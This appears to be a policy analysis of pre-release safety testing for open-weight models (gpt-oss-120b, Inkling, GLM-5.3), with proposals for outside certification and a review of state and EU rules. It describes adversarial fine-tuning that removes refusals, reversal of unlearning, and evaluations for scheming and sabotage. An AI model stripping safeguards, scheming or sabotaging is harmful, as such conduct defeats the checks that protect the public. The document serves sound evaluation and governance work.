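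Size is one likely reason. The outside studies of TAR and other unlearning methods used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-120b has about 15 times as many. Another is that OpenAI kept its fine-tuned weights private and published only an outline of its method, part of which relied on in-house data. Outsiders could build a new attack, but if their result differed from OpenAI's, they couldn't change one thing at a time to find out why. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes opacity as a common problem in misuse assessments. It may keep dangerous information private, but it makes the assessments' quality harder to verify and their findings harder to compare.

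*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), released shortly before gpt-oss, provides open-source software for testing open-weight models with and without their safeguards. It notes that developers' public disclosures didn't suggest they were comprehensively evaluating what their models could do without safeguards. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) measures harmful capability and assumes an attacker who can fine-tune on public data, but it covers specialised biology models rather than general language models, so it can't confirm or contradict OpenAI's estimate.

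Recent reporting has focused on refusals instead. According to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a 2026 Financial Times report in The Irish Times, journalists removed the refusals from a Meta model in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The software's maker counts more than 3,500 altered models and 13 million downloads.

The journalists showed that an altered model would answer questions it had previously refused. This doesn't test OpenAI's capability estimate, which already assumed that an attacker would remove the refusals. The journalists didn't compare the model's answers with those of experts or other models, and a model that answers a question about a poison may still be wrong or no better than a search engine.

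If refusals can be removed as quickly from gpt-oss, people with far less money than the attacker in OpenAI's threat model could get much of the gain in biology that OpenAI measured.

An outside test of gpt-oss would also be harder to interpret than the test of TAR. Qi et al. knew when their attack had succeeded because the undefended model's score showed how much knowledge there was to recover. gpt-oss has no such reference score, so an outside team that did worse than OpenAI couldn't tell whether a weaker attack was the reason.

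## How Inkling and GLM-5.3 were tested before their weights were released

In the summer of 2026, two developers published the weights of new models and explained publicly why they thought doing so was safe. Thinking Machines, an American company led by Mira Murati, released Inkling in July. Z.ai, a Chinese company, announced GLM-5.3 in August and published its weights about two weeks later. Thinking Machines didn't count Inkling among the most capable models, but in Z.ai's own tests GLM-5.3 found software flaws slightly more often than the best closed models did. The questions about gpt-oss apply to both releases: whether the developer fine-tuned its model as an attacker would and with what budget, which outsiders saw the method or the model, what the developer published, and whether an outsider could have delayed the release.

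### Inkling

Thinking Machines focuses on customisation. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported on 15 July that the company wasn't trying to beat OpenAI or Anthropic on benchmarks, and that users could already fine-tune Inkling on Tinker, its service for adapting models. The company therefore expects ordinary customers to fine-tune the model. When they do so on Tinker, the company hosts the training and has some chance of noticing misuse. But it also put the full weights on Hugging Face, and anyone who downloads them can train the model unobserved.

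Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which describes the safety testing, came out 16 days later. By then the company had also released Inkling-Small, a smaller model whose weights it had held back for testing.

The company ran its own evaluations on both models. Some tested what the models knew about offensive cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could use that knowledge in realistic settings. Others covered everyday misuse, including harmful requests to a model that was working with tools. Another set paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. The results were in line with those of other open-weight models, which is not very surprising, since Thinking Machines had used data generated by existing open models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, in the final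 phase of training.

Four outside organisations had access to Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's policies, and Handshake AI tested how the model treats vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and cybersecurity. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell when someone was testing it.

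This evaluation was independent and covered more subjects than the gpt-oss review, which dealt only with biology and cybersecurity. However, FAR.AI was the only one of the four evaluators assigned to those two subjects, whereas OpenAI had consulted three on them.

Thinking Machines also ran a fine-tuning study "to elicit worst-case capabilities", which was OpenAI's aim too. The study included Inkling-Small, whereas OpenAI had left out the smaller gpt-oss model. But Thinking Machines' summary of its tests doesn't describe the attacker it had in mind or how much computing power it used, so readers can't tell how much to trust a reassuring result.

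From these three kinds of test, Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already pose. This is a claim about marginal risk only. The company recognises that a model can add risk without advancing the frontier of dangerous capability, so it also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, ease of customisation or accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use. Considering these factors was sensible, because benchmark scores can miss their effects. For example, a model that can look at a photograph of a failed experiment might help a novice more than a text-only model with the same score.

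The four testers could have influenced the decision, since they had the model before the public did. But Thinking Machines describes the conclusion as its own and doesn't say that a tester's objection would have held up the release.

### GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, more than six times as many as gpt-oss-120b. Z.ai built it from the same base as GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it had released in June. The company writes in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that every improvement came from post-training, the training done after a model first learns from large amounts of text, and that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected".

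Accounts differ on how far Z.ai intended GLM-5.3's cyber skills. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* describes them as appearing while Z.ai trained the model in longer and more varied software environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws but hadn't intended its ability to exploit them to grow so much.

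Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Its launch post, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), promised to release the weights "in two weeks after launch". Z.ai gave more detail on X the same day. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that access would go first to a select group of launch partners and then widen "through a consistent and responsible process". Z.ai would use the two weeks to complete its security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. It would open the most sensitive cybersecurity functions only to verified users, through a "trusted access" programme. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

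Concordia AI and Z.ai later wrote in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that vetted security partners first evaluated GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then Z.ai opened broader access and the programming interface, and finally it released the weights. But according to *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter post Interconnects published on launch day, subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan could already use the model. Perhaps the partners had tested it before the announcement, or perhaps only the sensitive functions went to them first. Either way, paying customers were using GLM-5.3 on Z.ai's servers while the company was still assessing whether to release the weights to the public.

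Z.ai had also named the release date before it finished testing, so it is hard to see what result would have stopped the release. It could have delayed, but it kept to the date. ilSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) reported that the weights came out after about two weeks of evaluation and hardening, less than the 14 business days that OpenAI had allowed for each of its reviewers' recommendations.

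The safeguards were screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training affects the weights. People who run GLM-5.3 on their own hardware can leave out the screening and monitoring, and they can fine-tune the refusals away. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", which refers to models altered to stop refusing. The trusted access programme can likewise restrict the version on Z.ai's servers but not a downloaded copy. Z.ai acknowledged on X that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

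One control remains after release, though it affects only businesses that comply with the licence. The licence requires some companies that host the model for others, and whose revenue exceeds a set threshold, to undergo a security review by Z.ai.

The delay could give defenders a head start. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai has listed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, and the company offered to scan other projects' code. Each flaw that maintainers fix before the weights come out leaves attackers with the same model one fewer to exploit. But two weeks is a short time to write so many fixes, and many users install them late.

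GLM-5.3's model card covers 16 benchmarks, three of them on cybersecurity. It reports no test of a version without refusals, no adversarial fine-tuning and no outside review. On two of the cybersecurity tests, Z.ai gave the model one attempt at each task, while OpenAI had given gpt-oss 12. Z.ai's scores therefore understate what an attacker who keeps trying could get from the model.

GLM-5.3 is evidence that fine-tuning can add substantial cybersecurity ability. Z.ai made it by further training the base model of an already public system, and the score on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on real software flaws, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss had brought only a small gain in cybersecurity.

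These results can't be compared directly because the models, tests and budgets differ. The training material also differed, and this probably mattered. OpenAI used 264 competition puzzles, whereas Z.ai used tasks that resembled long stretches of real engineering work and needed so many simulated workspaces that it had AI agents build some of them. Wallace and colleagues had named their small and uneven datasets as one reason a stronger attack might exist, and Z.ai's result makes that more plausible. An attacker would still need much of Z.ai's skill and computing power to do the same, but wouldn't have to train a model from scratch.

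### The framework that Z.ai helped to write

Concordia AI and Z.ai consider adversarial fine-tuning necessary before an open release. Their framework uses GLM-5.3 as its example of a staged release but doesn't mention any such test of it, and Z.ai reported none. The framework is voluntary and came after the release, so Z.ai didn't break a rule, but GLM-5.3 is still an odd choice to illustrate good practice.

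The framework assumes a stronger attacker than OpenAI did. It distinguishes ordinary users who rely on published tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams that can do full fine-tuning, and well-resourced actors whose expertise, data and computing power are comparable to a model developer's. Concordia AI and Z.ai want developers to judge a model by what the well-resourced actors could get out of it. OpenAI's attacker had a large budget but couldn't have built a comparable model. Applying the stricter standard to GLM-5.3 would mean asking how much another round of Z.ai's own kind of training would add.

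Deciding whether the resulting risk is acceptable means weighing where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it makes possible, and how well society could withstand the harm. Because nobody can recall released weights, Concordia AI and Z.ai argue that the capability threshold for danger should be lower for an open model than for a closed one. But they give no number for this and recommend a holistic judgement, so outsiders face the same problem as with OpenAI's High rating.

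The judgement puts the model in one of three zones:

- In the green zone, the risk stays broadly acceptable even if someone fine-tunes the model maliciously, and the developer can publish the weights.
- In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with extra measures, such as staged release, access for vetted researchers, or hosting the model while the developer evaluates a full release.
- In the red zone, the model has crossed a line in a field such as cyber offence or biological threats, and the developer suspends or postpones the release.

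How much scrutiny a release needs depends on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation, a third-party audit and continuous monitoring. Standardised tests and shared safety guidance are enough for a model that matches them, and a model well below them needs only simplified evaluation.

GLM-5.3 is hard to place on this scale. It scored higher than every closed model in Z.ai's table at finding flaws, which would call for an audit, but it was well behind at exploiting them. The framework doesn't specify which result should count. Under the framework, an audit of an open-weight model also needs full access to the weights and the model's internal workings. Z.ai's partners worked in controlled settings, and neither company says whether they could fine-tune the model.

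Measuring a model against the closed frontier is also difficult because the frontier moves. An open model can be well below the best closed models of 2026 and still be more dangerous than o3, which OpenAI used as its reference for gpt-oss in 2025. A model that might have rated High a year earlier would then get the lighter treatment. An open model that matches a closed model's capability also doesn't necessarily match its risk. Concordia AI and Z.ai recognise this when they argue for lower thresholds, but their audit scale doesn't reflect it.

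They recommend that developers retest the affected parts of a model after any material change in its training, including post-training, instead of relying on earlier safety assessments. A developer that had carried over its assessment of GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 because the base model hadn't changed would have missed that the new model's ability to build exploits had doubled.

### The three releases side by side

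| | gpt-oss-120b | Inkling | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer fine-tune it for worst-case abilities? | Yes, in biology and cybersecurity | Yes | The model card reports no such test |
| Attack budget | Threat model assumed a seven-figure computing budget | Not given in the summary of tests | None reported |
| Outsiders who saw the method | METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang | Not given in the summary of tests | None reported |
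| Outsiders who used the model before release | SecureBio | Scale AI, Handshake AI, FAR.AI and Apollo Research | Selected security partners |
| Published evidence | Research paper, model card, and responses to recommendations | Kinds of test, names of testers and conclusion | Benchmark scores and a description of safeguards |
| Safety claim | Below High, with little marginal risk | No material marginal risk likely | Safety evaluations complete |
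| Could outsiders delay release? | No, they could only advise | No such power described | No such power described, and Z.ai had set the date |

OpenAI published the most about its attack on its own model and let outsiders criticise it in detail. Thinking Machines let more organisations use its model directly. Of the three, only Z.ai set a public waiting period between announcing a model and publishing its weights.

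### How close open models are to closed ones

How close GLM-5.3 came to closed models depends heavily on the test. On the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, it scored 60 in August 2026, tying with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and trailing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 61 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 63. The index combines nine evaluations of economically useful work. The gap was small for a model that anyone would soon be able to download, though this was partly a matter of timing, because stronger closed models have come out since.

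Z.ai's cybersecurity results give a less even picture. The table uses the figures in its model card.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding and confirming flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (building attacks on real flaws) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (attack tasks solved out of 869, six-hour limit) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

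GLM-5.3's lead over each rival on CyberGym is smaller than the 95% margin of error, which is about 1.8 points for a score of 84.5% on 1,507 tasks. It solved fewer than half as many ExploitGym tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai accepts that the model is better at finding and verifying flaws than at deeper exploitation or complete operations.

It is unclear which Anthropic model Z.ai used for comparison. The model card lists the scores under Claude Fable 5, while Baptista and Chen attribute them to Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 without cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. If Z.ai tested the model with safeguards on, they may have lowered its scores, and the real gap could be larger than the table suggests. Nobody had independently verified Z.ai's results when Reuters reported them.

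Outside tests have also given mixed results. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering flaws. But when the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 in July, it didn't achieve arbitrary code execution, the most severe outcome, on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on 20 tasks on average. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 have the same score on the general index, so a developer can't infer how well its model would build attacks from its general ability.

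DeepLearning.AI's article interprets the Kimi K3 result as a sign that alarm over open models may exceed the threat. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had warned after the launch of GLM-5.3 that open models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models, so it has an interest in that view. But the Kimi K3 result doesn't show whether alarm over GLM-5.3 is excessive, because GLM-5.3 scored 22 points higher on ExploitBench in Z.ai's tests.

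### Whether a model can still be "below High"

OpenAI could support its rating of gpt-oss below High by pointing to o3, a stronger model with the same rating. A developer with a model like GLM-5.3 would struggle to find a similar comparison in cybersecurity. The closed models that outperform GLM-5.3 at building attacks include one that Anthropic restricts to vetted organisations because of its capabilities, and being weaker than that model doesn't show that GLM-5.3 is safe.

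A developer could still argue for a rating below High because GLM-5.3 might be unable to carry out a whole attack by itself, as Z.ai's remarks about deeper exploitation suggest. But that argument would need direct evidence, such as tests on complete attacks with scores from human professionals for comparison, which OpenAI lacked for gpt-oss. Biology needs its own tests, and GLM-5.3's model card doesn't report any.

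Developers of less capable models can probably still reach this finding for now, since a small model may remain weaker than o3 even after a serious attack. Inkling's developer instead compared the model with other open-weight models and claimed only that it added no material risk.

The claim that a release adds little risk becomes easier to make as open models improve. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticised OpenAI's conclusion about gpt-oss as "based on a moving target", and noted that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models without presenting comparable evaluations. A release raises the baseline for marginal risk whether or not its developer tested the model. In early August 2026, an open model that scored 50% on ExploitBench would have been far ahead of Kimi K3. A month later, it would have been slightly behind a model that anyone could download,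 and its developer could truthfully have said that it added little risk.

Judging releases by marginal risk can therefore let total risk grow through one large step as well as many small ones. If a single developer releases a much more dangerous model, every other developer can justify releasing models up to the same level of risk. Careful developers can't prevent this, and it doesn't make their reasoning about marginal risk wrong, because withholding a model that only matches what is already public does little to protect anyone. But a statement that a model adds no material risk doesn't show how dangerous open models have become.

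### When a model fails the test

If a fine-tuned model turns out to be too dangerous, the developer needs a plan other than publishing it with a warning. The developers reported no failed tests in any of the three cases, so the plans are largely untried.

Thinking Machines proposes to choose the most open form of release that the evidence supports and to widen access in stages. If a model is too dangerous to download, the company could still offer it through a monitored API, allow fine-tuning on its own servers, or give access to vetted defenders. It argues that a model it holds back today may become less risky as defences improve, and could be opened later. It also warns that it must move through the stages quickly, because what defenders learn from a model loses its value once more capable models arrive. The company released Inkling directly on Hugging Face after testing.

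With a staged release, a fine-tuning test can help decide who gets access and for how long, not only whether to release the weights. This makes good sense for cybersecurity, since defenders can use early access to find and fix flaws. It would help less against biological threats, because a hospital or vaccine programme can't do much with a few weeks of early access.

The developer could also try to remove the dangerous ability and keep the rest. Thinking Machines wants to know whether filtering the initial training text or intervening later can reduce capabilities that depend on specialised knowledge, which it calls an open research question. O'Brien and colleagues had already found filtering more durable than safeguards added after training. The framework also cites researchers who reversed the effects of leading knowledge-removal methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.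 Others have tried to confine selected abilities to separate modules that the developer can withhold at release, but only in small models.

Leaving dangerous material out of training may work better for biology than for cybersecurity. Much of what would help someone make a biological weapon is specialised information that a developer can omit. GLM-5.3's ability to attack software grew along with its ability to write and repair it, and these abilities probably draw on many of the same skills. Z.ai could have left out the tasks that rewarded finding flaws, but the exploitation skills that surprised the company came partly from training that wasn't aimed at exploitation. A developer that removed a cyber capability this way would have to repeat the fine-tuning test to see how cheaply an attacker could restore it.

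Delay can also let a developer release a model without having made it any safer, because the model's marginal risk falls if a rival publishes a comparable one during the wait. Something like this happened with gpt-oss. Thinking Machines' rule that each stage should widen access "only when the evidence supports it" guards against releasing by default, provided the developer decides in advance what evidence would justify the next stage. Announcing a release date before the tests are finished, as happened with GLM-5.3, works against that rule.

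## What it would take to turn a review into a certificate

Outsiders took part in testing gpt-oss, Inkling and GLM-5.3, but in each case the developer drew and announced the conclusion. With a certificate, the conclusion would come from the outsider. The difference matters beyond gpt-oss because OpenAI hopes to use methodology reviews in other areas where outsiders can't easily run the tests themselves. If such reviews become common, people may start to treat them as certificates.

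### Six requirements

A certificate is useful only if someone who had no part in the testing can rely on it. That person needs to know what the certifier examined, what standard it applied and what evidence it used, and needs to trust that the certifier could have refused to issue it. This gives six requirements, which the gpt-oss review met to varying degrees.

| Requirement | gpt-oss review | Why |
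|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Not met | OpenAI has published a general definition of High capability, but not the scores that count as High |
| An exactly identified object | Partly met | The reviewers advised on a method after seeing it applied to o4-mini, and OpenAI then used it on two versions of gpt-oss-120b |
| Evidence the certifier can verify | Partly met | The reviewers read descriptions and transcripts, but only SecureBio used the fine-tuned gpt-oss |
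| Independence | Partly met | Payment didn't depend on the result, but OpenAI chose the reviewers and built their advice into the test |
| Freedom to publish a refusal | Not met | METR needed OpenAI's approval for its statement |
| A stated scope | Met | METR listed what it had reviewed and what it had not |

METR noted that OpenAI had asked it to judge whether the reasons for the thresholds were clear, not whether they were valid. A certifier wouldn't necessarily have to judge their validity either. A lift inspector can check a lift against a safety standard without having written the standard or agreeing with all of it. But people other than the developer must be able to criticise the standard, so somebody has to publish it. If OpenAI kept writing its own criteria, a certificate would show that gpt-oss had met those criteria, and other experts could argue that they were too lenient.

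It is easier to identify the model being certified when its weights are open. A company can change a model on its own servers at any time, but a downloaded file stays the same. A certifier could record the file's cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if even one parameter changes. Anyone who downloads the model could then check that it is the certified version. The certificate should also identify the version that the developer attacked, since OpenAI's paper and model card used different versions of gpt-oss-120b.

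An adviser shouldn't certify a procedure it helped to improve, so the simplest way to meet the independence requirement is to have one organisation advise and another certify. That may be hard to arrange while so few organisations have the necessary skills. OpenAI acknowledges this shortage when it calls for more investment in qualified assessors.

### The smallest changes that would close the gaps

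Closing these gaps would not require a new law or a public testing laboratory. Some of the necessary changes already have advocates, and the others follow from what went wrong or remained unclear in the gpt-oss case.

| Change | Gap it addresses | Who has proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Register thresholds before testing | Published criteria | METR |
| Give the reviewer the fine-tuned model and the training logs | Verifiable evidence | Concordia AI and Z.ai propose full access to the weights; adding the logs is an inference from the gpt-oss case |
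| Have the reviewer run a modest attack | Verifiable evidence | Inference from the gpt-oss case |
| Publish a signed conclusion before release | Freedom to refuse | Inference from the gpt-oss case, though state laws already require signatures on company audits |
| State the attack budget | Scope | Qi et al. propose limiting claims to specific threat models |
| Set an expiry condition | Scope | Concordia AI and Z.ai propose retesting after material changes; expiry itself is an inference |

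METR would ideally like developers to publish fixed risk thresholds and not revise them for each new model. Because new tests make this difficult, it also suggests a compromise where developers update their thresholds regularly but share the specific figures with the public or outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses them.

For a certificate, readers would need to see the thresholds, not just reviewers. The developer could deposit them with the reviewer before the first test and publish them with the results. The deposited document would need to list the tests, the human baseline for each, how many tests a model has to pass to count as High, and how to treat statistical uncertainty. If a test is so new that no human has taken it, the developer can register the rule for calculating the baseline instead of a number. OpenAI could have done this for TroubleshootingBench by committing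 in advance to the 80th percentile of the experts' scores.

OpenAI could even keep its "holistic judgment", provided that this judgment could only make a rating stricter. OpenAI could then use unpublished evidence to move a model up to High, but not to excuse a model that had crossed a published threshold.

The developer already has the training logs, so sharing them would take little work beyond the necessary security. They would show which settings the team tried and abandoned, whether any run failed because of a bug, and whether scores were still rising when training stopped. A score that was still rising would be a strong reason to continue the attack. The transcripts METR read record a finished model's attempts at tasks, so they can't show any of this.

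OpenAI already gives some assessors versions of its closed models with fewer safeguards, so the full access that *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* requires for audits would not be entirely new.

A reviewer could run a much smaller attack than the developer's, since most of the biology gain for gpt-oss came from the parts of the attack that needed the fewest resources. The reviewer would repeat the attack several times and report the most successful run, since a single run can fail by chance.

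The purpose would be to find mistakes in the developer's attack. Let D be the developer's best score on a test, R the reviewer's best score, T the registered threshold, and m a margin for uncertainty. A reasonable rule would be to certify the model as below the threshold only if

max(D, R) + m < T

If R is higher than D, the reviewer's small attack has beaten the developer's large one. The developer probably made a mistake or overlooked something, and should repeat its attack before anyone certifies the model, even if both scores are below the threshold. If R is lower than D, the reviewer has learned less, because a smaller attack should do worse. The reviewer has at least confirmed that the tests run properly and found no small attack that beats the developer's.

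On TroubleshootingBench, T is 36.4%. If each of its 52 protocols counts once, as in the comparison with human experts, m is about 13 percentage points, so both scores would have to be below about 23%. This standard is demanding, but a developer could reduce the margin by using more protocols.

The reviewer would then sign one of three conclusions before the developer published the weights: the evidence meets the criteria, it doesn't meet them, or it is insufficient to decide. The third option is important because a reviewer under time pressure might otherwise approve a model for lack of a clear reason to refuse. METR's statement on gpt-oss contained none of these conclusions.

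The contract could give the developer a fixed number of days to check the reviewer's report for trade secrets and dangerous details, but no power to block publication of the conclusion. Stating that a model did not meet published criteria reveals neither. The developer could still release the model after being refused a certificate, unless a law prevented it, but the refusal would be public.

Casper and colleagues point out that researchers measure tampering attacks in several ways, including tokens, training steps, computing power and effort, and that the choice of fine-tuning data has a large effect on how well an attack works. A certificate should therefore state the attack budget in full, including the money spent, the number of runs, the settings tried, the tools available to the model, and the fine-tuning data and the expertise behind it.

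The certificate should expire, even though nobody can recall the weights, because people will keep using it after release. Companies may rely on it when choosing a model to build on, and other developers may cite it when they claim that their own model adds little risk. It should lapse on a fixed date, or earlier if someone publishes an attack within the stated budget that beats the certified score. An attack that exceeds the budget wouldn't prove the certificate wrong, but it would be a reason to ask whether the budget is still realistic, especially as computing power gets cheaper.

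Society's ability to withstand the harm, one of the factors that Concordia AI and Z.ai weigh, also changes over time. A model that was acceptable when few people could use it for an attack might not be acceptable later, even though its weights have not changed.

### What existing rules could recognise

Several rules introduced since 2025 deal with outside assessment of AI. None produces the kind of certificate described above, though some could give one legal weight.

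| Rule | What it covers | One model before release? | Open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A large developer's compliance with the act and its own safety framework | No, the audit is annual | Yes, for models above a computing threshold |
| California SB 813 | Official recognition for organisations that assess AI risks | Possible, but voluntary | Not singled out or excluded |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors who check controls needed to comply with state law | Not usually | Not singled out or excluded |
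| EU code of practice | Risk assessment of the most capable general-purpose models | Yes | Yes, for models with systemic risk |

#### Illinois

Illinois requires large AI developers to undergo annual independent audits, under a law Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. It is the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on these developers, and its audit requirement goes further than either state's law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

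The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits, starting in 2028, of developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. An auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses its internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report.

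This audit covers a company's compliance. A developer could release a model in February and receive the audit report in December, too late to influence the release. However, the auditor gets access to unredacted material, so it might see the kind of internal thresholds that OpenAI withheld from METR.

The act clearly applies to open weights, because its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to use, modify or copy. The definition excludes giving a model to someone mainly for research or evaluation, so a developer could send weights to a reviewer without triggering the duties that come with a release. Those duties include publishing a summary of the risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part.

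The computing threshold would probably have excluded gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI reported 2.1 million hours of training on H100 chips, or about 7.6 × 10^9 seconds. Each chip can do at most about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, so those hours allow at most about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, less than a sixth of the threshold. If OpenAI's figure covers all the training, a law designed for the most dangerous models would not have required an audit of this release, because the threshold measures computing power, which is a poor guide to what an attacker can do with the model.

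Under the act's definition of catastrophic risk, a developer also couldn't dismiss a danger as marginal because DeepSeek or Qwen already provides the same information. The definition excludes information that is already publicly available in a similar form, but only if the source isn't a general-purpose AI model. It is narrower in cybersecurity, where it covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. It may not cover a skilled attacker using a fine-tuned model as a tool, which was closer to OpenAI's concern.

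The biology start-up in METR's example, which retrains gpt-oss and publishes the result, could also escape the audit. The act counts the computing power used to modify an existing model, apparently along with the power used to train the original. But however dangerous the modified model was, the start-up would be subject to the audit only if it had more than $500 million in revenue.

A developer could still use the act to make a certificate binding on itself by promising in its framework to publish no weights without an outside reviewer's signed conclusion. The annual auditor would then have to check whether it had kept that promise, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The incentive to keep it would be limited, because those sums are small for such companies and a developer can revise its framework as long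 as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

#### California

California chose to regulate the assessors. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set rules by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and models. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes the scheme as voluntary, and the law explicitly doesn't require anyone to hire such an organisation.

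An organisation like METR or SecureBio could apply for this status and then review an open-weight model before release. Once designated, it would have to reach its conclusions free of the developer's control, and it couldn't accept payment that depended on the result. But the law doesn't guarantee it the right to publish those conclusions. Its annual report to the state covers its methods, funding and governance, not its conclusions about particular models.

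It is also unclear how well the law fits testing before release. The agency must consider whether applicants can assess a model "in operation", and a copy that a developer has fine-tuned for a test may not count as that. The agency could resolve this when it writes the detailed criteria.

Earlier versions of the bill would have brought California closer to certification. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analysed a version that would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by a model certified by a private body. A later version, according to the California Assembly, would have created a state commission to publish minimum and advanced standards for assessing models. The enacted law contains neither provision. In a lawsuit over harm, the fact that an audit followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, and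 the state doesn't endorse any model.

Removing the immunity was wise for open-weight models. Nobody can test every attack, so a certified model could still cause serious harm, and the immunity would have denied the victims a remedy because of a certifier's mistake. The weaker provision still gives a careful developer some reason to seek a good audit.

The other California law regulates auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they will have to register with the state from 2029 before conducting a covered audit, which checks controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. A review of a fine-tuning method wouldn't normally qualify, but it might if a developer had promised such testing in its published safety framework, since California already requires large frontier developers to follow those frameworks.

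AB 1405 is a useful model for what a reviewer should write. It requires an auditor to describe the audit's limits, including any important evidence or access that was missing. METR's note on gpt-oss already did much of this. The auditor must also sign and date a statement that it followed the law's requirements. That statement covers how the auditor did the work, not whether the model is safe. The report goes to the company that commissioned it, and the law doesn't require the company to publish it.

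The law also bars auditors from evaluating an assessment they materially designed. If METR's recommendations had shaped OpenAI's fine-tuning test enough, METR might have been barred from auditing it later. This supports having separate advisers and certifiers.

#### The EU and the White House

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals with individual models and gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. For a model with systemic risk, the developer prepares a safety report for the EU's AI Office before putting the model on the market. The developer also brings in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer can't find qualified evaluators. The AI Act's exemptions for open-source models don't apply to models with systemic risk.

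The code is therefore the closest match to the gpt-oss case, and an outside review of a fine-tuning attack could be part of such a report. But the AI Office receives the report and doesn't issue a certificate. The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 training operations, and gpt-oss-120b was probably below that figure, so even this lower threshold might not have covered it.

In September 2026 the White House and six technology companies agreed to a voluntary accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures concern how a company is run and don't amount to a test of one model. Google, Meta and OpenAI all signed the accord and have all released open-weight models, so their controls could extend to such releases. The accord probably couldn't replace the Illinois audit, because it is voluntary and Illinois accepts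 compliance with a federal rule instead of its own only if that rule requires independent audits.

### Objections to certification

Critics of certification worry that it would make people feel safer than they should. At a hearing on AB 1405, reported by Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce argued that it was too early to register auditors because AI auditing lacks objective standards. She warned that a registry without them "will promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality and will breed distrust". Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared registered AI auditors to the accountants whose audits make financial statements credible.

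Bennett has a good point about the state of the field. The enacted version of AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and for attacks on open-weight models they mostly aren't. Casper and colleagues found no standard procedures for testing models against tampering, and no general understanding of which attacks a tester must include and which are redundant. At the time, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. They also warned that the lack of common tests encourages developers to pass evaluations with superficial safeguards.

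The comparison with accounting is also limited, because accountants check records of past events, while the certifier of an open-weight model has to predict what strangers will be able to do with it.

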